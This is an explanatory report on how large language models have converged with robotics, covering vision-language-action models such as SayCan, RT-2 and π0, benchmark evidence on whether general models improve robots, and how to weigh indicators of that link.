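# The convergence of AI language models and robotics, and how to monitor it

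## Background: robots, language models and how they met

For most of their history, robots and language software had little to do with each other. Robots came from mechanical engineering and control theory, and they moved along paths that an engineer had worked out in advance. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, came from research on text. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, with no hand-written rules for what to say. Since 2022 researchers have been combining the two, first by having an LLM plan a robot's tasks and later by training networks of the same kind to output the robot's movements directly. The field is still too new to have a settled name. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists "physical AI", "embodied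 AI" and several other labels, and notes that people often use the first two interchangeably.

### What counts as a robot

Members of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's international association, use the definition of a robot in ISO 8373, the robot vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. In plainer words, a robot is a machine with motors, controlled by a program, that determines at least some of its own movements. A draft revision of the standard keeps the definition unchanged.

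Software alone fails this test because it is not a mechanism. A mechanical arm that a person steers by remote control and a factory cart that follows markers on the floor also fail, because they lack autonomy. The federation calls such machines "robotic devices", but it includes some of them, such as surgical machines, in its totals.

IFR's *World Robotics* (2025), the federation's yearly market report, also leaves out machines that seem to fit the definition well. It excludes self-driving passenger vehicles, everything military and nearly all drones. A driverless car moves itself with some autonomy, but the federation omits it because it regards carrying passengers as the business of the car industry, which it does not represent. euRobotics, a European robotics association, counts driverless cars and drones as robots. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) does too, and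 adds remotely operated surgical instruments. Two totals for "robots" can therefore differ because one includes whole industries that the other leaves out.

Most of the new AI goes into three kinds of robot. Industrial arms stand in one place and do repetitive factory work such as packing and palletising. Mobile robots clean floors or carry goods through warehouses. Their makers usually sell them as "autonomous mobile robots". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) treats that phrase as marketing, since a robot is autonomous by definition. If a mobile robot has an arm on top, the IFR counts it twice, the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

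Humanoids have a roughly human shape, and the argument for them is that buildings and tools already suit that shape. Stanford Emerging Technology Review grants the point but adds that other robots do many of the same jobs better, including material handling and repetitive assembly, and that copying the human body raises the cost. The differences in hardware are large, as VerWey's figures show. (A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move; lidar measures distance with laser light.)

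| | Industrial arm | Mobile robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Fixed base, 4 to 7 rigid links | Wheeled platform | Full body, about 20 to 30 degrees of freedom |
| Motors | 6 or 7 | 2 to 4 | 20 to 30 or more |
| Power | Fixed supply | Battery, 1 to 3 kWh | Battery, 2 to 4 kWh |
| Sensing | Joint positions, little else | Lidar, cameras, proximity sensors | Depth cameras, force, touch and balance sensors |
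| Price | $20,000 to $150,000 | $15,000 to $80,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 |

Many robots use no AI at all. The early robotic vacuum cleaners had none, and an industrial arm can work for years without any.

### Why handling things stayed hard

A technician traditionally programs an industrial arm with a teach pendant, a handheld control unit. The technician moves the arm to each position the job requires and saves that position, and the arm then repeats the sequence. Manufacturers such as ABB, FANUC and KUKA also supply simulation software in which a customer can write and check the program before running it on the arm. Both methods work because the factory delivers each part to the same place, the same way up.

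Work that involves contact is more demanding. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) gives the example of an arm that writes on a whiteboard without crushing the marker. Engineers have known how to do this for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as though it had a spring and shock absorber attached, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. But the method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task, according to Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A different pen or a tilted board means more engineering. Soft materials are harder still. VerWey reports that arms which handle boxes and car parts well "fail spectacularly" with the stretchy fabrics of textile manufacturing.

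Robots have improved much faster at walking than at handling objects. Engineers once wrote equations for a simplified model of the robot's legs. They now use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and run many simulated attempts until a neural network can keep the body balanced. New electric motors also helped, because they give way slightly on impact and so let a robot survive the failures that learning involves. These two advances account for some of the progress visible in today's humanoids. Neither came from language models, although the first relied on the neural networks and fast chips that language models also use.

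Robots' physical abilities are uneven. Fortune (2025) reported from an AI conference that a humanoid may manage a backflip and still struggle with a staircase or a glass of water. When Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics in early 2026 whether the company's humanoid, Digit, could handle any stairs or doorway, he said, "Not reliably." One reason is that handling objects requires control of force as well as position. A real egg and a steel egg of the same shape need the same hand position but very different grip force, and a stiff, heavy robot that controls only its position will do damage when it makes a small error. Many robots avoid this by moving slowly.

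This general pattern is called Moravec's paradox. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to give computers adult performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both extremely well without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he argued that it feels hard mainly because people are not yet good at it.

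*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. According to the essay, AI researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, because those are the interesting ones. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups produces an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty in the remaining tasks. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning made object recognition work in about 2012.

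This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, and a better one to using it as a forecast. It does not refute the narrower observation that machines played championship chess long before they could reliably clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) offers an explanation for this that does not depend on evolution alone. People cannot put physical skill into words, so a pupil with an expert's written instructions for the violin still has to practise. Nor does anyone post instructions online for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, so a model can learn little about such skills from web text. If this explanation is right, the paradox describes a shortage of data and should weaken as recordings of physical behaviour accumulate. Physical Intelligence builds robot models from such recordings, so it has a stake in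 the conclusion, but experiments can test the claim.

### How the models learn, and the terms for them

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program slightly adjusts the network's numerical parameters after each error. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The model learns grammar and a great deal of general knowledge because it needs both to predict that much text well.

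Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, selected for a purpose. It turns a pretrained LLM into an assistant that follows instructions, and it works for robots too. Physical Intelligence pretrained a model on many robot tasks, then taught it to turn a sock inside out by fine-tuning it on about eight hours of data for that task.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it can identify which object on the counter is the sponge. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "wipe the counter", and outputs the movements of the robot's arm. Developers usually make a VLA by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes how Physical Intelligence built its first VLA, π0, on Google's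 VLM PaliGemma. VLAs are the most common kind of robot foundation model, which is any model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many robot tasks.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model as a VLA only if it generates control commands itself. A system that looks at a scene and picks "grasp" from a menu of ready-made skills does not qualify, however well it understands the scene.

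In robotics, a policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A VLA is a policy, but so are some networks that don't involve language, such as the one that keeps Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas upright. A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its joints, grippers and sensors. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, runs on three embodiments: two different pairs of table-mounted arms and a humanoid called Apollo. The same command produces a different movement on each because their joints differ in number and arrangement.

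Transfer means success on objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from the training data. For example, π0.5, a successor to π0, transferred to new places when it cleaned rooms in homes that were not in its training data.

Most robot training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each recorded attempt at a task is called an episode. A 2023 system called ACT learned fine two-handed skills on a pair of low-cost arms from 50 demonstrations per task. Operators also use teleoperation to rescue a robot that is stuck. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it, so the main deficiency must be in the control. Most of the other experts in the article expected that robots would also need better hands and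 touch sensors.

### From planners to robot foundation models, 2022 to 2026

Language models entered robotics in 2022 as planners. Google's SayCan, for instance, used an LLM to choose the next step from a list of skills the robot already had. Kawaharazuka and colleagues point out that this fixed set of skills limited how far the robot could go beyond familiar tasks.

Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in July 2023 with RT-2, a vision-language model (VLM) that output robot movements as text. Surveys disagree about whether RT-2 was the first such model. Kawaharazuka and colleagues apply the label to RT-1, a Google model from December 2022, while Kadam and Parsa class RT-1 as a precursor because they reserve the term for systems that start from a pretrained VLM.

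In 2024 the technique spread beyond Google. Two teams released open models, Octo in May and OpenVLA in June, which other laboratories could download and adapt. Both were trained on data from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million episodes contributed by 21 institutions. Investors also backed young companies that specialise in models for robots. According to VerWey, Physical Intelligence raised $400 million that year and Skild AI raised $300 million.

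By 2025, large technology companies had their own robot foundation models. In March 2025, Google introduced Gemini Robotics, based on its general-purpose Gemini models, and NVIDIA released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoids. OpenAI reportedly reopened its robotics division early that year.

The field broadened again in 2026, and some of the new systems depart from the VLA design. Qwen-VLA (May) uses a single model to handle objects and navigate. In March, NVIDIA previewed GR00T N2, part of a family built on video models instead of language models. These video models are trained to predict what will happen next in a scene. According to Kadam and Parsa, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (November) are general models that control robot arms by planning the task, then writing and running the control code. This approach is closer to the planners of 2022 than to RT-2, except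 that the model now also writes the program that controls the movement.

Roboticists still disagree about vision-language-action (VLA) models, although the models are widely used. Tedrake favours doing what worked for language models, which is to collect data on a large scale and pretrain large models. Frank Park, co-author of the textbook *Modern Robotics*, told Quanta Magazine that the VLA approach is "doomed to fail". He wants to rebuild the models from the foundations up so that they learn force and acceleration.

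## What would make this one development, and what would show it

Tedrake and Park disagree about how to build a robot's model. A broader question is whether robots now improve because language models improve. This question has three plausible answers.

In the one-development reading, language AI and robotics have become a single field, so better general models also make robots more capable. In the borrowed-component reading, robotics uses vision-language models from language AI much as it uses batteries from CATL and cameras from Sony, and its own data and hardware still determine how fast it advances. In the side-by-side reading, each field advances for its own reasons, and the two are linked mainly by investment and publicity.

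### The best case for each reading

The view that AI language models and robotics are one development gained a lot of support in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promoted the model for computer use, software engineering and science. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a standard set of robot tasks, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Astra chose the gripper's positions itself, whereas earlier LLMs had mostly handed instructions to a separate robot model.

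Other general models can do this too. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), coding agents (LLMs that write and run programs) controlled real robots and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups. The ability doesn't seem to come mainly from memorised robot movements. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra's success rate fell by 23 to 32 percentage points when it had to output joint movements directly. If Astra relies on more general abilities, such as spatial reasoning, ordinary progress in LLMs should keep carrying over to robots. According to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, people in the business now think this could change how investors value start-ups that build specialised robot models.

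Much of the evidence for a borrowed component comes from the same general models. RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, compared four of them with specialised policies. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) found a similar split when LLMs controlled a simulated humanoid. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Worn gears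 and expensive parts cannot explain those failures, because the robot was simulated.

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue in *Position* that there is a reason in principle for the split. Captioned photographs record what objects look like but not what happens when someone pushes them, so they leave out properties such as weight and friction. More training on images and text cannot supply this information, however large the model. The argument is sound for a robot's first attempt, but weaker for a model that observes the result of each movement and corrects itself, because each attempt supplies some of the missing information. In the RoboColiseum tests, when researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the model needed about twice as many decisions.

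The case for side-by-side progress is that the same investors and chips support both fields, so the two could rise together even if neither depended on the other's results. Robots' recent progress in walking, for example, did not come from language models. The boom in chatbots also did not produce an immediate boom in robots, and VerWey notes that new industrial robot installations fell worldwide between 2023 and 2024. Investors have responded more readily to the excitement. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reviews a failed forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off for lack of paying uses. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, while evidence of commercial use remained thin.

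### Physical AI or embodied AI

The choice of name matters if publicity is one of the links between the fields. VerWey treats physical AI as the broader term, covering any system that perceives, reasons about or acts on the physical world. Embodied AI usually means a system with a body through which it experiences the world directly. NVIDIA's definition of physical AI includes self-driving cars and "smart spaces" as well as robots. A network of warehouse cameras that tracks forklifts could therefore be physical AI without being embodied AI.

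The dispute has little technical content, but it affects what people count. A company can enter the physical AI market by changing how it describes an existing product. The Bank of America Institute charts a rising number of daily posts about physical AI on the social network X. Better robots could explain the rise, but so could investor excitement or more companies adopting NVIDIA's preferred term.

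### The feedback loop, link by link

VerWey describes a feedback loop that could link the two fields. Better AI models make robots more capable. Better prospects for using robots attract investment, which lets firms develop their hardware and make more of it. Better hardware collects better data, which improve the models. VerWey writes that, in theory, the loop could lead to something like Moore's law, the long run of steadily better and cheaper computer chips.

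The loop compounds only if its links pass on enough of each gain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links passes on 90% of any percentage improvement. After one circuit, 59% of the original gain remains. Each later circuit adds less, and the total effect is about 2.4 times the original gain. If four links pass on everything and the fifth passes on a tenth, the total is only about 1.1 times the original gain, so one weak link is enough to remove most of the compounding.

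Better models will make better robots only if the model is what limits the robot, and if it runs fast and cheaply enough to use. Astra pauses for seconds at a time before it moves. Williams notes that it is also too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model for when the internet connection fails. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis from a company that ranks robot policies, puts the top LLM at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark. The most direct evidence would be how success, time and cost change when a developer installs a new model without changing the robot.

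**From better robots to investment.** Investors may fund robotics companies whether or not the robots improve. They valued the humanoid maker Figure at $2.6 billion in early 2024 and at $39 billion nineteen months later. State of AI attributes this to investors betting that humanoids could become a platform, as well as backing current deployments. That kind of investment can also stop for reasons unrelated to robots, such as a fall in AI shares. Evidence for this link would be that customers renew and expand their orders after a pilot, and that funding goes to the firms whose customers do.

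**From investment to cheaper hardware.** Costs fall when suppliers make large numbers of the same part, but robot makers rarely order in bulk. According to VerWey, each company assembles its own combination of components, so suppliers make small batches at slim margins and tend to serve larger customers, such as aerospace, first. Some parts for humanoids, including touch sensors and the planetary roller screws that drive certain joints, are not yet ready for mass production. One Japanese firm, Harmonic Drive Systems, has 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes. Engineers also learn slowly from hardware, because it takes time to find out whether a part failed because of fatigue, its surroundings or a manufacturing error. Falling prices for a part whose specification hasn't changed, or several robot makers buying the same part, would be good evidence that investment is leading to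 cheaper hardware.

**From hardware to data.** More robots produce more useful data only if they do varied work and someone records it. Amazon reports that it has a million robots, but recordings of a robot carrying shelves around a warehouse don't show how to fold a shirt. VerWey adds that suitable real-world data are expensive to collect and hard to organise. A firm may also keep its recordings to itself, so that they help only its own model. The number to look for is hours of usable recording per robot, with paid work counted separately from sessions staged to collect data.

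**From data to better models.** The one-development reading gains support if adding robot data to a general model also makes it better at work other than controlling robots, such as reasoning about space or designing a machine part. If the data improves only robot policies, the loop can succeed entirely within robotics, with a VLM as its starting point, and that would still fit the borrowed-component reading.

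Finding out whether the loop works would therefore not settle the question. If general models become able to control robots with very little robot data, robots could improve quickly despite weak links from hardware to data and from data to models.

### Where the predictions differ

All three readings predict more funding, more publications and better demonstrations. They make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

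| What changes | One development | Borrowed component | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better VLM, with the same robot and robot data | Success rises on most tasks | Robots understand instructions better but handle objects little better | Little change |
| A new general LLM comes out | Robot scores jump within weeks | Handling improves only after developers add robot data | No consistent jump |
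| Robot data or parts run short | General models make up much of the loss | Robots stall while LLMs keep improving | Robots stall while LLMs keep improving |
| Investors withdraw, but LLMs keep improving | Robots keep improving | Robots slow as spending on data and hardware falls | Robots slow |
| Funding for both fields rises | Expected | Expected | Expected |

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the test in the table's top row. It attached VLMs of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters to the same action module and trained that module on the same demonstrations. On simulated kitchen tasks with 30 demonstrations each, every model from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters succeeded 22% to 26% of the time, and the 552-billion-parameter model succeeded 31% of the time. On another benchmark, with altered objects and scenes, the largest model succeeded 45% of the time and none of the smaller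 ones exceeded 31%. On a real two-armed robot, the largest model plugged in a charger nine times out of ten, compared with four out of ten for a 2-billion-parameter model.

These results favour the view that this is one development, with some qualifications. The largest model also came from a different developer and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation, so size was not the only difference. In the charger test, a version built on π0.5 succeeded eight times out of ten, and ten trials are too few to distinguish that from nine successes. The VLM in π0.5 is much smaller but had already learned from large amounts of robot data, so robot data and a much larger VLM may be partial substitutes.

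Among smaller models, general ability has been a poor guide to robot performance. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine VLMs into robot policies by the same method. Starting from a pretrained VLM was better than starting from nothing, but a VLM's scores at answering questions about images predicted robot success on only one of three simulated benchmarks. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) found almost no gain on one benchmark between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. In real-robot tests for *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), larger VLMs were not consistently better, and only one of the three candidates, PaliGemma 2, ever folded a shirt. The choice of VLM can still matter a great deal. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reported gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points from changing only the VLM's weights, but the new weights came from further training for robot work.

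In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a VLM to pick up a cucumber 93% of the time without any robot data, by drawing the gripper's axes onto the camera image. The VLM folded a towel in a third of attempts and generally failed at harder tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or hanging a cup on a peg. The borrowed-component reading describes the small VLMs inside most current VLAs fairly well. The case for one development depends on the largest models, and most of the controlled evidence on those so far comes from one experiment.

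The timing of releases is another test. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score in Playground's index by 281 points in eight days, about a fivefold increase in the odds of outscoring a rival whose score stayed the same. Robot hardware cannot have improved that much in eight days. The jump is hard to reconcile with the reading that language models and robotics are separate developments advancing side by side, at least for benchmark performance.

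The evidence does not settle which of the other two possibilities is right. Across 21 LLMs, Playground found that better coders were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orderings). But GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robots far better than its coding ability predicted, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better than its predecessor at coding but only modestly better with robots. Playground believes that some laboratories are now fine-tuning their models for robots, though it acknowledges that public results cannot establish the cause. If so, the two fields share firms and models, but progress still depends on robot-specific training.

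### How much an observation should count

An indicator is useful when its value is more probable under one reading than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much difference this makes. For two readings A and B and an observation E:

P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A) ÷ [P(A) × P(E given A) + P(B) × P(E given B)]

Suppose the one-development and borrowed-component hypotheses start out equally likely. For illustration, say that robot scores have a 0.6 probability of jumping soon after the release of a general model that had no new robot data if the one-development hypothesis is true, and 0.2 if the borrowed-component hypothesis is true. Seeing the jump raises the probability of one development from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the corresponding probabilities of a rise in funding for robot start-ups are 0.8 and 0.7, seeing that rise increases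 the probability of one development from 50% to only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%.

A rise in funding is weak evidence, partly because it is the more likely of the two observations under either reading. It would take nine independent observations that weak to outweigh a single jump in scores. In practice they would not be independent, because funding rounds, valuations and news coverage all respond to the same enthusiasm. The absence of an expected event is also evidence. If no jump follows the release, the probability of one development falls to 33%. If funding fails to rise, the probability falls to 40%, a larger change than a rise would have produced.

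A robot's overall success rate is often a weak indicator in this sense. Chen and colleagues point out that a higher rate may mean that the robot understands instructions better, that it handles objects better or that the test resembles its training data. They propose tests that vary these things separately. For example, an experimenter could change a box's weight while keeping its appearance and the instruction the same.

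Indicators also differ in whether they change before the outcome of interest (leading) or after it (lagging). An indicator can be both, as with investment, which comes after better models and before larger factories. Patent counts lag badly, because filings can take years to appear in the data. Leading indicators give earlier warning, but they mislead if the next step doesn't happen. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014. By 2016 it had installed 40,000, according to VerWey. Anyone who treated the announcement as a leading indicator would have greatly overestimated how many robots Foxconn would install, and the count that corrected the error came five years later.

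Indicators also lose value when firms optimise for them. Suppose a high benchmark score has a 60% chance of occurring if robots have become generally capable and a 20% chance if they have not. Once every developer tunes its system for that benchmark, those chances might rise to 90% and 80%. Starting from even odds, a high score would have raised the probability of general capability to 75% before the tuning, but would raise it to only 53% afterwards.

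Something like this may already be happening. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that well-designed supporting software and plenty of attempts could bring scores on many isolated benchmarks close to the maximum. Huxiu reports that when NVIDIA researchers put Astra into their own robot software, scores on all their benchmarks rose overnight to about 99%. Yet in November the top LLM in Playground's analysis fully completed only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks.

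Test scores are harder to inflate when the test changes. Artificial Analysis lets each model practise and then scores it in new rooms, with different lighting and task details. Results that a customer pays for are also harder to inflate, which is one reason State of AI now tracks contract renewals, maintenance and intervention rates. But a company can lower its intervention rate by giving its robots easier jobs or running them more slowly, so the rate means little unless the company also reports what the robots did and how long they took.

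## How a language model comes to control a robot

Whether a better language model makes a better robot depends partly on what the model controls. If it only chooses the robot's next task, a better model will choose better tasks, but the robot won't move any better. If it also produces the movements, a better model can improve those too. Since 2022, engineers have given the model more direct control over the motors. At each step, they have had to reconcile a large, slow network with a robot that needs new commands many times a second. They state these rates in hertz (Hz), or times per second.

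### The language model as planner

Google's SayCan separated choosing an action from carrying it out. An LLM asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. To prevent this, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, restricted the LLM to skills the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge", and weighted each choice by the probability that the skill would work at that moment.

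The inputs are the person's instruction, the steps taken so far and the current camera image. The LLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, reads the text and gives the probability that each skill's description comes next in the plan. A separate network looks at the image and estimates whether the robot would complete the skill from where it is now. The researchers trained that network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts is a probability. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

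score = P(right next step, given the instruction and steps so far) × P(success, given the current scene)

The product is the probability that a skill makes progress if a failed skill makes none and a successful one makes progress with the probability that the LLM assigned. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view.

| Skill | LLM's probability | Chance of success | Product |
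|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The LLM alone would have sent the robot to grasp a sponge it could not see. Using the product, SayCan selects "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot has found one, SayCan adds the completed step to the text and scores the list again. Picking up the sponge might now have a 0.80 chance of success. If the LLM gives that skill a probability of 0.70, the product is 0.56, and no other skill can score higher. The cycle ends when "done" has the highest score. The LLM's slowness matters little because it runs once per skill rather than once per movement.

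Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a valid sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were valid. In a real office kitchen, the share of valid plans fell slightly, to 81%, but the share of instructions carried out fell to 60%.

The researchers also replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model. The share of tasks with a valid plan fell to 70%, and the share completed fell to 61%. Ahn and colleagues presented this as the first evidence that better language models make better robots. However, PaLM improved the robot's plans but not its ability to carry them out. The number of tasks completed was 88% of the number planned correctly with PaLM, and 87% with FLAN.

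SayCan's weaknesses came from the same division. When the team added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed a third of them. On long tasks the LLM often stopped too soon, for example after fetching one of two objects. If a skill failed, the LLM got no feedback, so it could continue with a plan that had already gone wrong.

### Movements written as text

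*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) fine-tuned VLMs to write the robot's action as a string of numbers instead of choosing it from a menu of skills. Software then converted the numbers into a movement of the arm. The VLMs needed no new parts, because they output the numbers as tokens, just as they output words.

Each answer contains eight numbers. One ends the episode or lets it continue, three give the gripper's change of position, three give its change of orientation, and the last gives how far it should open. RT-2 divides the permitted range of each of the seven continuous quantities into 256 equal bins and writes the number of the bin that contains the value. An example, with invented ranges and bins numbered from 0 to 255, is a movement of 2 cm forwards and 5 cm down, with a 15-degree turn about the vertical axis and the gripper fully open.

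| Quantity | Movement | Range | Fraction of range × 256 | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | +2 cm | −10 to 10 cm | 0.60 × 256 = 153.6 | 153 |
| Sideways | 0 cm | −10 to 10 cm | 0.50 × 256 = 128 | 128 |
| Up | −5 cm | −10 to 10 cm | 0.25 × 256 = 64 | 64 |
| Roll | 0° | −45° to 45° | 0.50 × 256 = 128 | 128 |
| Pitch | 0° | −45° to 45° | 0.50 × 256 = 128 | 128 |
| Yaw | +15° | −45° to 45° | 0.667 × 256 = 170.7 | 170 |
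| Gripper opening | 100% | 0 to 100% | 1.00 × 256, capped | 255 |

The model's whole answer is "0 153 128 64 128 128 170 255", where the first 0 means "continue". Software can recover the movement by taking the middle of each bin. Bin 153 covers 1.95 to 2.03 cm, so the arm moves forwards 1.99 cm. The error in position along any axis is at most 0.4 mm, which is good enough for most work in a kitchen.

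Brohan and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on a mix of the robot recordings and the web images and text on which it had originally trained. They found that the resulting policies handled unfamiliar situations better than policies fine-tuned on robot data alone. While the robot was working, they also restricted the model's output to valid action tokens, so it could not reply to an instruction with a sentence.

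RT-2's main weakness was speed. A language model produces its tokens one after another, and the largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, could output only one to three movements a second. It ran on Google's AI chips in a data centre, and the robot queried it over a network. A 5-billion-parameter version reached about five movements a second. That is fast enough to move a can across a counter, but a two-armed robot with 14 joint and gripper values to set 50 times a second would need 700 tokens a second at one token per value. Physical Intelligence later shortened the token sequences with FAST (2025), which compresses a stretch of movement before turning it into tokens, much as JPEG compresses a photograph.

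### Continuous movements: flow matching and action chunks

Physical Intelligence's π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) generates movements as continuous numbers rather than bins. It adds a new 300-million-parameter network, the "action expert", to PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM. The model takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The action expert then generates the next 50 commands for all the joints together, in a block called an action chunk. At 50 Hz, a chunk covers one second.

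Flow matching, a relative of the methods behind AI image generators, trains such a network to turn random noise into one plausible movement. This works even when there are several good ways to do something, whereas simply training the network to predict the recorded movement and penalising the error does not. If half the demonstrators reached around a mug to the left and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the mug.

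In training, a program takes a recorded chunk A and the observation o that went with it, meaning the images, instruction and joint angles. It draws random noise ε of the same size as A and a mixing level τ between 0 and 1, then blends the two:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network v, with adjustable parameters θ, receives the blend and the observation. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement, which is A − ε. The training objective is the squared error of that prediction, averaged (E) over many recordings and noise samples:

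L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

For a single joint with a recorded command of 0.6, noise of −0.4 and τ = 0.25, the blend is −0.15 and the correct prediction is 1.0, the command minus the noise. Three quarters of the path remains, so adding 0.75 × 1.0 to −0.15 gives the recorded command of 0.6. Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, but their rule for generating movements requires the sign used here.

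To produce a movement, π0 starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 × v_θ(A^τ, o)

If the predictions are perfect, ten steps take the joint in the example from −0.4 to 0.6. For the mug, the first steps move towards a mixture of left and right, and the later ones settle on one side or the other, depending on the starting noise.

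The VLM processes the images and instruction once, and all ten steps reuse the result. According to Black and colleagues, the whole computation takes about 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, including 27 milliseconds for the ten steps. A 50 Hz robot then executes 25 of the 50 commands before π0 generates a new chunk.

π0 therefore sends commands 50 times a second but looks at the scene only twice a second. If a mug slides in the half-second between looks, the arm keeps reaching for the mug's old position. Looking more often shortens the delay, but successive chunks of commands may then follow different approaches to the task and make the arm jerk.

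π0 also learned everything it did from recordings, and Black and colleagues needed two kinds. Training only on expert demonstrations does not teach a robot to recover from mistakes, since experts rarely make them. Training only on varied, lower-quality recordings does not teach it to work efficiently. They therefore pretrained on the varied recordings and fine-tuned on good ones, using 5 hours for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. For some long jobs, such as clearing a table, they added a separate VLM that broke the job into instructions like "pick up the napkin". The planner from SayCan had come back, above a model that could do far more with each instruction.

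### Two speeds: a slow VLM and a fast controller

π0 has to run its VLM before it can start a new chunk. Two humanoid systems from early 2025 removed that constraint by letting the VLM work at its own pace while a faster network moved the body. Both developers call the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of slow and fast thinking.

| | Figure's Helix (February 2025) | NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (March 2025) |
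|---|---|---|
| Slow VLM | 7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 Hz | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 Hz |
| Fast controller | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz | About 0.9 billion parameters, 120 Hz |
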